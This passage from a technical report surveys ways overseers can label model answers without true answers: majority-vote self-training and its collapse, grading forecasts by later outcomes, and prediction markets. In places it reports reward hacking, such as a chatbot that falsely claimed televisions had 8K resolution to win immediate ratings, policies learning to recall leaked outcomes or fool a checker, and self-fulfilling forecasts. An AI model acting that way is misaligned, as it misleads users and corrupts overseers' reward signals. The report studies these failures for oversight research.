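An overseer can detect this kind of collapse without knowing any true answers, by counting how often the same final answer appears across unrelated questions. Counting does not detect a model that settles on a different wrong answer for each question. Shafayat and colleagues saw the model settle on one answer per question when they trained it on only 30 AIME problems. Accuracy stayed high, and they suggest the model ran out of disagreements to learn from before it found a single answer to give to every question.

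### Why training often improves the model first

Many runs improve even though some of the votes are wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain this in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* by looking at a whole batch of questions. Each update changes parameters that all the questions share, and a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. If wrong labels on different questions push the model in unrelated directions, their effects mostly cancel, while the effects of the right labels add up.

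They measured the cosine of the angle between an update based on imperfect labels and one based on true labels. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and a negative cosine means the update from imperfect labels points away from the true one. The figures below are for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Labels | Share of rewards that are wrong | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
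| True labels, reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True labels, reversed by a shared rule | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True labels, reversed by a shared rule | 31.4% | −0.13 |

Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1. The shared rule reversed the labels of the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones, so training on those labels reinforced the same mistake on every question. Egashira and colleagues found the same pattern in judges' errors.

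Training on other questions can correct a wrong majority. Of 66 hard problems on which Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was initially wrong, the majority was right on 13 after 20 steps of training on vote labels for other problems. True labels still worked better. Over the same 20 steps, they raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, while vote labels raised it to 77.2%.

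These runs were far shorter than those that collapsed. A habit of answering 0 affects all the questions, so the error would not cancel in the same way. The starting model matters too. Among the models that Rahman and colleagues trained on votes, only those specialized in mathematics improved without later collapsing. Llama-3.2-3B also began to benefit after they trained it on worked reasoning, and it gained more if it had been trained on additional mathematical text before that.

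### Adding outside evidence to the vote

One remedy is to give extra votes to solutions that pass a check. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns the calculations in each solution into a short Python program. If the program's output matches the solution's final answer, that solution gets extra votes.

Suppose the example with shares of 45%, 35% and 20% has 100 samples. The check verifies 15 of the 35 right answers and 3 of the 45 leading wrong ones, and each verified answer counts five times. The right answer then gets 20 + 75 = 95 votes and the wrong one gets 42 + 15 = 57, so the vote now produces the correct label.

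With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 20.8% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 15.8% after training on the plain vote. Averaged over three mathematics tests, the five models' gains ranged from 1.5 to 2.9 points. The program follows the solution's calculations, so it can expose arithmetic errors but may repeat a misreading of the problem. There may be no program to run for a claim about history or for strategic advice.

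True labels on a few questions also help. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of the DAPO problems with their answers and used them to stop training when performance was near its peak. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) instead uses a small number of true labels in training, choosing the questions where replacing the vote with the true answer would change the training signal most. This prevented a collapse that still happened when the questions were chosen in other ways.

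### Leaving uncertain questions unlabelled

*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards the leading answer only if it has a large share of the samples and a clear lead over the second. Otherwise, the method trains only on labels for answers it classifies as wrong. If the top two answers had shares of 45% and 35%, an overseer using this approach could leave both unlabelled and flag only the scattered remainder. If the 35% answer were right, every flag would be correct, but the flags would catch only 31% of the wrong samples. On a harder question, the right answer might be among the scattered ones.

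Shafayat and colleagues kept only the third of DAPO problems on which the base model's samples agreed most. The accuracy gains then lasted through several passes over the data. But the model learned only from problems on which it was already fairly consistent. Bahuguna's results also show that agreement can be a poor predictor of whether the majority answer is right.

### Rewording the question and slowing the labels down

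*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways to make a collapse less likely. In the first, another model rewords each question, and the majority answer to one version becomes the label for answers to the other. A wrong answer that depends on the wording may then lose its majority, but a model that answers 0 to both versions still gets full reward. Training was stable on MATH but still collapsed on a 14,000-problem version of DAPO.

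The second method takes the vote from a "teacher", a slowly updated average of the policy's past versions. At each step, the teacher moves 1% of the way towards the current policy at first and 0.01% late in training. A new behaviour in the policy therefore takes a long time to affect the labels, and until then the policy gets no reward for it.

Training with the teacher was stable on both sets. After training on DAPO with the teacher's labels, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 91.9% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K, compared with 64.1% when trained on its own votes and 85.1% when trained on true answers. On the harder MATH-500, the corresponding figures were 77.8%, 73.4% and 83.6%. The teacher makes a runaway majority less likely but provides no way to tell which majorities were wrong at the start.

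A developer could also take all the votes from a frozen copy of the starting model. Shafayat and colleagues found this method stable and about as accurate as using fresh votes. Zhang and colleagues got better results when the model supplying the votes kept updating. Wilson and colleagues found that a frozen model's labels were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but pushed the model being trained much less strongly in the right direction.

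### Rewarding rare answers

Developers can also add an exploration bonus, which is extra reward for answers that few other samples give. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, November 2026) shows how large the bonus must be. For an answer that appears N times in a group of G samples, the bonus is −c × ln(N/G), where c sets its strength.

Suppose seven of eight samples agree. Each of the seven gets 1 for matching the majority plus a bonus of c × ln(8/7), and the eighth gets only a bonus of c × ln 8. The rare answer gets more if c is above 1/ln 7, or about 0.51. At c = 0.6, it gets 1.25 and the others get 1.08, so training works against the majority answer before the samples become unanimous. If the developer adds the bonus after GRPO has divided the rewards by their standard deviation, it has to be two to three times larger to have the same effect.

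The test used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that the majority answer was initially wrong on half of them. Without the bonus, one answer took over on 66–79% of the tracked problems. With the bonus at c = 0.6, this happened on less than 2%.

| | Before training | Vote only | Vote and bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample is right | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| At least one of 32 samples is right | not given | 56.1% | 71.0% |
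| Best of 32, chosen by a separate scoring model, is right | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

The bonus kept the right answer among the samples much more often but lost most of the gain in single-sample accuracy. Hwang and Hwang also prove that a bonus that treats all answers alike cannot change their order. If the wrong answer starts at 45% and the right one at 35%, the wrong one stays ahead however strong the bonus is. The proof covers only one question in isolation, so it does not rule out the corrections Wilson and colleagues observed, which came through other questions.

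To benefit from the surviving right answers, the overseer needs another way to recognize them, such as the scoring model in the last row. That model did best with samples from before training, so on these problems even training with the bonus gave it worse answers to choose from.

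## Waiting for the outcome and grading afterwards

If a model's answer is about something that has not happened yet, the overseer can wait and compare it with the result. Because the result comes from outside the model, this comparison can expose a mistake that the model usually makes, which a vote among the model's own answers cannot do.

### Turning an answer into a dated prediction

Suppose a city asks a model whether a new toll will reduce traffic on a bridge, and the model says yes. A developer grades this answer by its outcome in five steps.

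1. Turn the answer into a prediction with a date and a resolution rule, which states what evidence will settle it. Here the model could give the probability that the city's published counts show at least 10% fewer vehicles in March 2027 than in March 2026.
2. Freeze what the model can know, by showing it only documents from before the prediction date.
3. Store the whole attempt, including the reasoning and any searches, and wait. The alternative is to replay the past, by asking the model to forecast from an earlier date something that has since happened.
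4. Score the probability with a proper scoring rule.
5. Attach the score to the stored attempt as its reward, and update the policy.

The label applies only to the rewritten prediction. If traffic falls by 8%, the prediction fails although the original "yes" was right.

### Replaying past events

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained Qwen3-32B to forecast using past news. Their software wrote yes-or-no questions from news articles and showed Qwen only articles from before each prediction date. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read later news and decided whether each event had happened. It never saw Qwen's answers, so Qwen could not learn to influence its decisions.

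The training set had 5,120 questions with prediction dates from July 2024 to January 2025. The policy made four forecasts for each question, and the reward was the logarithmic score. The test questions had later dates. The same software produced 500 of them, and people wrote the other 293 for the forecasting site Metaculus. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Lower is better for both measures.

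| Model | Brier score, news | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, news | Calibration error, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.243 | 0.247 | 17.3% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.248 | 0.239 | 18.6% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.226 | 0.211 | 17.0% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on outcomes | 0.198 | 0.179 | 6.0% | 10.4% |

The trained model beat one with seven times as many parameters, but it had forecast poorly before training. Its logarithmic score on Metaculus was then 0.721, worse than the 0.693 it would have got by answering 50% to every question. Some of the gain may therefore have come from learning to be less confident.

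A useful baseline is to forecast the overall share of "yes" outcomes for every question. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested models without web search on resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On recent questions, this baseline scored about 0.216, and four Claude models beat it by only 0.024 to 0.033. Turtel and colleagues did not include this baseline, so it is unclear how well their model learned to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

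### Waiting for real events

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy on events that had not happened yet. Every evening the system gave the policy 500 questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether the high temperature in Dallas would be 84–85°F. The policy had to search the web at least once before answering. The system stored four attempts per question, looked up the outcomes the following evening, and used the Brier scores as rewards.

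They trained three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in this way for eight days, then gave the same 500 new questions to the version saved after each day. Accuracy, Brier score and calibration generally improved from day to day, although the paper shows these gains in charts and does not state their size. In a separate five-day test with other question formats, some of the trained models beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

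The models could look up prediction-market prices while they searched, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to find and copy other people's forecasts. Copying would not help on questions that nobody else has forecast.

### One outcome is not a verdict

Suppose a model gives each of 100 events an 80% chance. If the forecasts are accurate and the events are independent, about 80 will happen, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4. If only 70 happen, the result is 2.5 standard deviations below the expected 80. Accurate forecasts would give a result that low only about 1% of the time, so 70 is good evidence that the model is overconfident.

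A forecaster who accurately assigns 80% to each of 100 predictions should expect about 20 misses, so a single miss is not evidence of overconfidence. An overseer who flagged every miss would wrongly flag this forecaster about 20 times. The overseer can use a single outcome to reject a flat claim such as "traffic will fall by 10%", but not to reject a probability of 80%.

Training can still use single outcomes, because luck averages out over many questions. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the policy makes four different forecasts. The table shows each forecast's advantage under the method Turtel and colleagues used, which subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation.

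| Forecast | Event happens | Event does not happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.28 | −0.92 | +0.04 |
| 80% | +0.16 | −0.23 | +0.08 |
| 60% | −0.13 | +0.46 | −0.01 |
| 50% | −0.31 | +0.69 | −0.11 |

When the event does not happen, training pushes the policy away from the accurate forecast and towards 50%, but over many such questions the accurate forecast still gains the most.

Luck takes much longer to average out when outcomes depend on each other. If the 100 events came in ten groups of ten that all happened or failed together, the standard deviation would be 12.6 instead of 4, and 70 successes would be unremarkable.

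*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that grading forecasts by their outcomes rewards gambling. Suppose that in September 2024 several models forecast American politics in 2025. An honest model allows for either candidate winning the presidential election. A model that assumes one winner throughout has roughly an even chance of beating the honest model on almost every question. If a developer keeps whichever model scored best, it is likely to be one that gambled and got lucky. Testing over several periods, each with its own prediction date, makes this less likely.

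### Later information in replayed questions

A model that has seen text about an event can recall the outcome instead of forecasting it. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of a model that is shown a 2021 statement by the US central bank and has to predict whether inflation will rise. If its training data included commentary from 2022, it can recall that inflation rose. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) distinguishes leakage through a model's inputs from leakage through its weights. Hiding later documents from the model prevents only leakage through its inputs.

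Even hiding later documents is difficult. Paleka, Goel and colleagues restricted a web search to January–September 2024 and got a page, supposedly from January, that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. Search engines also use newer information to rank old pages. A search for "wuhan" restricted to dates before December 2018 returned prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became internationally famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

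It is safest to use only events from after the model's release, since its training data may include material from after the developer's stated cutoff date.

Small leaks can inflate scores a lot. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, consider leaked information that moves a forecast a fraction w of the way towards the true outcome. The Brier score then falls by the fraction

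w(2 − w)

Suppose the honest forecast is 60% and the event happens. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 80%, cuts the Brier score by 75%, from 0.16 to 0.04.

Leakage in training has the same effect as a false pass. The outcome is recorded correctly, but the reward goes to an attempt that recalled it, so the policy learns to recall outcomes. This shows when the policy forecasts much better on replayed events than on live ones.

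Zhang and Stadie show that a common test for leakage is unreliable. The test compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the models could not have memorized any outcome. Four of the five still did better on the older questions. A model's knowledge goes out of date after its cutoff, and the resulting drop in scores looks the same as leakage.

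They recommend two other tests. One looks for a jump in error at the cutoff, since error should rise gradually if there is no leakage. The other compares the model with a similar one whose training data ended before the events. Both tests can miss leakage. For example, the jump will be small if news of an outcome takes months to reach the training data.

Training on replayed events can also leak the answer to one question through another. Paleka, Goel and colleagues note that training a policy on who won an election gives it information about who won the primaries. Putting the questions in date order prevents this, but the policy has then always been trained on what happened shortly before each event, so it learns only short-range forecasting.

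### Questions that exist because they resolved

The choice of questions can reveal the answers. In 2021 somebody could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model given this question in a 2025 test of resolved questions can infer that the answer is "no", because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and the question could not yet have resolved "yes". Paleka, Goel and colleagues found that knowing a question had resolved was enough to answer at least 3.8% of one forecasting dataset and 10% of another.

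The bias is often towards "yes". Suppose a developer collects 1,000 questions about whether events will happen within ten years, and each event has a 3% chance of happening each year. After one year, about 30 questions have resolved, all as "yes", and the other 970 are still open. Training on those 30 would teach the policy to say "yes" with near certainty, although the chance over ten years is only 26%. Every sensible forecast would be graded as far too low, which is a false alarm.

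The remedy is to use only questions that will have an answer by the grading date, whatever the outcome. Questions written afterwards from news reports need extra care because reporters mostly cover things that happened. On one such dataset, even weak classifiers could exceed 80% accuracy by using shortcuts in the questions.

Dropping unresolved questions causes a related bias. In FutureWorld, an average of 35.65% of the questions had no retrievable outcome on schedule, so only about 320 of each day's 500 produced labels. Some of the unresolved questions were about events that had been postponed or cancelled, so a policy trained only on the resolved ones gets little practice at predicting delays.

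### Outcomes that are recorded wrongly or that the forecast changes

Resolution rules can be ambiguous, and whoever applies them can make mistakes. Traders have disputed several of Polymarket's settlements. Paleka, Goel and colleagues cite error rates of 1–5% for an automated system that resolved questions by searching the web.

Random errors in the recorded outcomes make the policy too cautious. If the record is wrong 3% of the time, an event that is certain to happen will be recorded as happening only 97% of the time, so the best-scoring forecast is 97%. This does little harm for most questions, but it matters for rare disasters, where the best-scoring forecast would be about 3% even if the true probability were 0.1%. An overseer can estimate the error rate by having a second person independently resolve a sample of questions, starting with those where a confident forecast received a large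 penalty.

A forecast can also change the outcome. If a model warns that a bridge will probably fail within a year and the city repairs it, the bridge stands and the warning looks wrong, even though it was useful. Conversely, a forecast that a bank will fail can come true because it frightens customers into withdrawing their money. A policy rewarded for accuracy would benefit from making self-fulfilling forecasts like this. During training, a developer can prevent both problems by keeping forecasts from anyone who could act on them, but nobody should withhold a serious safety warning.

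### Consequences that arrive weeks later

Outcomes are even harder to use when they depend on a long series of decisions. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) had 16 models run the buying desk of a simulated produce wholesaler for 90 days. In some simulations, a restaurant that received less than it ordered bought less over the following weeks. Across 859 runs, only three models made a higher average profit than a simple fixed rule for buying stock. The rule made $6,412 and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, made $7,749.

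The agents' decisions could hide evidence of their mistakes. The records did not show how many shoppers had wanted a product that was out of stock, so an agent that bought too little could see low sales and take them as evidence that its low forecast had been right.

Agents could notice a problem without fixing it. Bansal and colleagues examined 323 runs, by nine of the models, in which customers reacted to short deliveries. In 21.4% of these runs, the agent wrote that its short deliveries had caused orders to fall. It both wrote this and arranged emergency supplies for all its customers within three days in only 3.7% of the runs. An overseer who graded the written analysis would have passed many agents that went on making the same mistake.

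The final profit shows that a run went badly but not which decision caused it. Grading shorter periods can make the outcome worse. An early experiment rewarded good restocking of single products, and the daily scores rose while profit over the 90 days fell.

The simulator offers a better way to assign blame, because researchers can return to any morning, change one decision, keep all later random events the same, and compare the profits. In 50 cases, two models wrote that they should order more of a product that had run out, but they placed the order in only 8. When the researchers replayed these episodes with the orders placed, the final value of the business rose by 1.3–2.7% of sales. This comparison produces a reliable "this is wrong" label for a particular decision, at least within the simulation.

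Bansal and colleagues also used replays for training. They returned to mornings between days 60 and 85 of earlier runs and had Qwen3.8-27B finish each run four times. A continuation earned a reward of 1 if it made more profit than the original run, and 0 otherwise. They then tested the trained and untrained models 12 times each on a business that neither had seen.

The trained model cancelled its protection for customers once per run on average, compared with 5.8 times before training. Its average loss fell from $5,984 to $4,495, but the 95% confidence interval for the improvement is about −$700 to $3,700. Each reward still covered between 5 and 30 days of decisions, so good and bad choices within a continuation received the same credit. The training also relied on returning to day 60 and trying again, which a real business cannot do.

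### Simulating the outcome instead

An overseer who cannot wait can ask a model to simulate what would happen. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did this for advice. People who rate advice immediately have to guess how it will turn out, and the advice influences their guess. A chatbot can therefore raise its ratings by making users too optimistic.

In the main experiment, a chatbot helped simulated customers choose between three products, whose features only the chatbot could see. One version was trained on ratings that customers gave straight after the conversation. In one example, it claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The other version was trained on ratings that customers gave after choosing a product and learning whether it met their requirement.

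Liang and colleagues then tested both versions on 200 people. Ratings are out of 5.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating straight after the chat | Rating after learning the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so an overseer who collected only those would not have noticed the problem.

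The simulation was unusually reliable because it contained the products' true features. A simulation of the bridge toll would have to rely on guesses. Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator's mistakes are less dangerous than a rater's because the simulator is not shown the conversation, so the chatbot cannot persuade it to predict a better outcome. That removes one kind of reward hacking, but the chatbot could still learn to recommend whatever the simulator wrongly predicts will go well.

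### Outcomes that are late or expensive

If an outcome takes a year, the developer may have replaced the model that made the prediction. The outcome is still useful, because a newer model can answer the same question from the original date. But the question can't test a model's forecasting if its training data includes the outcome, which becomes more likely as training cutoffs move forward. FutureWorld avoids long waits by using questions that resolve in a day, and Han and colleagues leave longer delays to future work.

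Some outcomes stay unknown unless somebody pays for a test. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed scientists about how AI had changed their work and found that bottlenecks were moving towards experiments and validation. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that 41% of the 637 scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The survey recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

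A laboratory with a backlog will usually test the ideas that look most promising. The resulting labels cover only ideas that somebody already found convincing, so they cannot show how many good ideas the laboratory rejected. Testing a small random sample of the rejected ideas would give an estimate of that number.

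## Prediction markets on whether an answer will fail a later check

Suppose an overseer can check only 50 of 1,000 answers, and the results will take months. A prediction market can give all 1,000 answers a provisional label now. People or models trade contracts that pay out if an answer fails a later check, and a contract's price is an estimate of the probability that it will pay out.

Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, proposed markets like this for scientific disputes, with research funders subsidizing the questions they cared about. Such a market pays traders for finding evidence as well as for having an opinion. In one imagined case, a laboratory spends $300,000 testing whether the neutrino, a subatomic particle, exceeds a certain mass. It keeps the result secret while it buys contracts, then publishes and makes $400,000 as the price moves. A trader who doubts a model's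 program could likewise profit by running it on unusual inputs before betting.

### From contract to label

1. Write the contract. It could pay 1 if a named specialist, after looking up every citation in a legal memo by a fixed date, finds one that does not support its claim. The wording can go wrong in the same ways as any resolution rule.
2. Put up money, so that traders with useful information can expect to profit.
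3. Let people or models trade, but keep out anyone who can influence the check. Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, gave psychologists $100 each to bet on whether published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Nobody could bet on a study they were helping to repeat.
4. Close trading, run the check and pay the winners.
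5. Turn the closing price into a label. The overseer can flag every answer priced above a threshold, or give the policy a reward of 1 minus the price.

If the prices are accurate probabilities, the average price of the flagged answers is the expected precision of the flags. An overseer who flags three answers priced at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 should expect about 73% of such flags to be right.

The price predicts the result of the check, which may differ from the truth. If the specialist misses 40% of bad memos, well-informed traders will set a price of 0.60 on a memo they know is bad. A policy that learns to fool the specialist will lower the price further, even if every trader can recognize the deception.

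### A market maker with b = 100

In an ordinary market, every trade needs someone to take the other side. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, points out that if one person knows something about an event, and everyone else knows that they themselves know nothing about it, no one will trade. The remedy is an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and adjusts its price after each purchase.

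Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, analyses the version that most later work uses. The program sells "wrong" shares, which pay 1 if the check finds the answer wrong, and "right" shares, which pay 1 if it does not. If it has sold w of the first and r of the second, then

price of a "wrong" share = e^(w/b) / (e^(w/b) + e^(r/b))

and a trade costs the amount by which it raises

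C = b × ln(e^(w/b) + e^(r/b))

The sponsor chooses b, which sets how many shares it takes to move the price. With b = 100 and no shares sold, C is 69.3 and the price is 0.50. If a trader buys 50 "wrong" shares, C rises to 97.4 and the trader pays the increase, 28.1. The price rises to 0.62. The trader gains 21.9 if the answer fails the check and loses 28.1 if it passes.

Suppose the trader believes that the answer has an 80% chance of failing.

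| Price after the purchase | Shares bought | Cost | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 50.0 | 28.1 | 11.9 |
| 0.80 | 138.6 | 91.6 | 19.3 |
| 0.90 | 219.7 | 160.9 | 14.8 |

The trader does best by moving the price to 0.80, because the profit from a trade equals 100 times the improvement in the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule.

The sponsor can lose at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69, on a market that starts at 0.50, however many people trade. If the sponsor expects 30% of answers to fail and starts the market at 0.30, the most it should expect to lose on average falls to about 61 per answer, but it could lose up to 120 on a single wrong answer.

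A smaller b reduces the sponsor's possible loss but makes the price easier to move. With b = 10, the sponsor can lose at most 6.9, but one trader could push the price from 0.50 to 0.99 by spending 39.

### Settling a random 5% of contracts

*Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) deals with a shortage of checks in SCORE, a US defence research programme. The programme called for confidence scores for 3,000 social science publications, but researchers would repeat or retest only about 250 of them. Traders who could guess which ones would be checked might study only those.

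An overseer can prevent this by choosing which answers to check at random after trading closes, as Dreber and colleagues suggested. Suppose the overseer draws 50 of the 1,000 answers, checks them, settles their contracts, and refunds every trade on the other 950. All the expected profits in the table then shrink to 5%, so moving the price to 0.80 earns 0.96 on average and moving it to 0.90 earns 0.74. Honest trading still earns the most, but its advantage falls from 4.4 to 0.22.

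Raising b to 2,000 restores the original incentives. The sponsor's largest expected cost per answer stays at 69, because the sponsor can now lose up to 1,386 but only 5% of the time. But traders must deposit enough to cover their possible losses, so moving one price to 0.80 now requires a deposit of about 1,833 instead of 92. Few people could afford that on many answers at once, though a developer whose traders are models can issue them credits.

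The scheme assumes that nobody can predict or influence the draw, and that traders care about their average winnings and not about risk. It also requires full refunds for unchecked contracts. If the overseer instead settled them at the closing price, traders could profit by buying shares and then pushing up the price.

The random checks also test whether the market's prices are accurate. If the prices average 0.30, about 15 of the 50 checked answers should fail, and 25 failures would be strong evidence that the prices are too low.

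If none of the answers will ever be checked, not even a random few, the overseer needs a different kind of market. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) describes one that pays traders according to a later trader's forecast.

### When prices decide which answers get checked

Checking the answers with the highest "wrong" prices gives traders a reason to distort those prices, even though it looks like a better use of a small budget. Suppose the overseer will check whichever of two answers has the higher price and refund all trades on the other. A trader thinks answer A's price of 0.80 is accurate but answer B's price of 0.20 should be 0.60.

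If the trader honestly raises B to 0.60, the overseer checks A and refunds the trade on B, so the trader earns nothing. The trader can do better by also pushing A down to 0.59. The overseer then checks B, where the trader expects to make 38, and refunds the dishonest trade on A, so the trader loses nothing on it. Answer A, the more likely of the two to be wrong, goes unchecked, and its price is left much too low.

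*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a more general result by Othman and Sandholm that in some markets used to make decisions, a fully informed trader can profit by causing a worse option to win. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), traders have reason to be honest if every option has some chance of being selected and the payments account for that chance. For example, an overseer could give answers priced above 0.50 a 20% chance of being checked and all others a 2% chance, then multiply traders' gains and losses on the checked answers by 5 and 50 respectively. Each trade would then have the same expected profit as if the overseer checked every answer.

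*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that the decision maker must sometimes pick an option that the forecasts rate as worse. This drawback matters less for an overseer, who needs to check some low-priced answers anyway to find out how many errors the traders missed.

### Results from replication markets

The best evidence on these markets comes from attempts to repeat published studies. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (*Predicting replicability*, 2021) pooled four projects in which researchers had bet on whether 103 findings from psychology, economics and other social sciences would replicate. They counted a closing price of at least 0.50 as a prediction that the finding would replicate, and a lower price as a prediction that it would not. The predictions were right for 75 of the findings, or 73%.

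Market prices were much more reliable when they predicted failure than when they predicted success. Of the 31 findings they predicted would not replicate, 28 (90%) failed. Of the 72 they predicted would replicate, only 47 (65%) did. Low prices therefore flagged failures with high precision, but they caught only 28 of the 53.

The markets missed some failures partly because the traders were too optimistic. The average price implied that 63% of the findings would replicate, but only 49% did, so a price below 0.50 meant serious doubt. An overseer could catch more failures by flagging everything below a higher price, such as 0.60, but would need known outcomes to choose that threshold well. Some of the apparent misses may also be real effects that the repeat studies were too small to detect.

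*Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker results for well-known psychology experiments. The market was right on 18 of 28 (64%), and predicting success every time would have been right on 16. A survey of the same traders was also right on 18. In the pooled data, surveys were right 66% of the time. Markets did 7 points better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Surveys are much easier to run, so an overseer should try one first.

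Critics argue that predicting which findings will replicate doesn't require even a survey. *Predicting Replication Outcomes*, from Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of psychology, applied a simple rule to the same 103 findings. The rule predicts that a finding will replicate only if the original study's p-value, the probability of getting a result at least that strong if there is no real effect, is below 0.005. It was right 72% of the time.

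Similar overall accuracy does not make the two methods equally good at producing flags, as the counts from both methods show.

| | Overall accuracy | Flag precision | Catch rate | Right findings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 73% | 90% | 53% | 6% |
| p-value rule | 72% | 72% | 74% | 30% |

In the earlier batch of 1,000 answers, 300 of them wrong, the market's error rates would give 158 correct flags and 42 false alarms, for a precision of 79%. The rule's error rates would give 221 correct flags and 210 false alarms, for a precision of 51%. The comparison is uncertain because the market's 6% false-alarm rate comes from three false alarms among 50 findings, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 16%. The blog's analysis found that the price and the p-value each added information, so using both may be better than choosing one.

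These markets also needed a lot of human attention. Each had between 26 and 193 trades, and Gordon and colleagues estimate that 90% of the total reduction in error came within the first 69. In the first round of SCORE, 218 people made 1,729 trades on 300 claims, or fewer than six per claim. A market maker can keep a market open with so few trades, but the price may reflect only one or two people's opinions. Training a model can require labels for millions of answers, so the traders would have to be models too.

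### A thousand traders built on one model

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, June 2026) tested a market of ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Each copy started with $100 and traded on which of two answers to a question was correct, using a logarithmic market maker with liquidity parameter b = 100.

The copies tended to be wrong on the same questions. The correlation between two copies' errors, ρ, was about 0.70. For N traders, this gives

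effective number of independent forecasters = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten traders are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and so are 1,000, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ. The figure for 1,000 is an extrapolation, since the largest market in the experiment had 40 traders, but the results up to that size fit the formula. One copy working alone was right 70.2% of the time, compared with 67.6% for ten trading together and 69.6% for forty.

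Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to training on human or AI preferences. In one 8-billion-parameter model, direct preference optimization raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, so the correlation may be lower on other subjects.

Mixing models from different families helps somewhat. The average correlation between them was 0.40, which makes ten traders equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more traders cannot raise that number above 2.5. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. An overseer could also give traders different tools or documents, so that they trade on different evidence.

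If few traders have anything distinct to add, continuous trading may not be worth the trouble. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, have each model submit one forecast and one stake. The combined forecast weights each model by its stake, and after the outcome the model receives

payout = stake × (own score − baseline − c × stake)

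The baseline depends only on the other models' forecasts and stakes, so a model does best by forecasting honestly, whatever the others do. Its best stake is its expected lead over the baseline divided by 2c. With c = 1, a model with an expected lead of 0.10 stakes 0.05, and one with an expected lead of 0.02 stakes 0.01, so the first gets five times the weight. In tests, weighting forecasts by stake matched methods that set the weights centrally. The models still needed questions with known outcomes to learn when to stake more.

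### Traders who want the price to be wrong

Some traders may care more about the label than about their winnings. A company whose model is under review would benefit from a low price on "wrong", and so would a policy that also trades and gets reward when its own answers pass.

Suppose the accurate price is 0.80 and a manipulator pushes it down to 0.30, with b = 100. The manipulator should expect to lose 53, and a trader who pushes the price back to 0.80 should expect to gain 53. Begin and colleagues cite Hanson's 2009 argument that manipulation can improve a market because it gives informed traders more to win.

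The argument assumes that somebody notices the manipulation and has the time and money to respond. Nobody can reverse a price push made seconds before closing, so an overseer could use the average price over the final day. Settling only a random 5% of contracts makes manipulation cheaper. With b still at 100, a manipulator's expected loss falls from 53 to 2.7, which is another reason to raise b.

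Begin and colleagues also instructed some traders to bet against the truth, and compared the market with a debate among the same agents. The debate was more accurate when one agent in ten was dishonest (74.0%, compared with 67.6% for the market), but the market was more accurate when nine in ten were (59.6%, compared with 44.0% for the debate). Misleading arguments spread through the debate, while each trader's influence on the market was limited by how much money it had.

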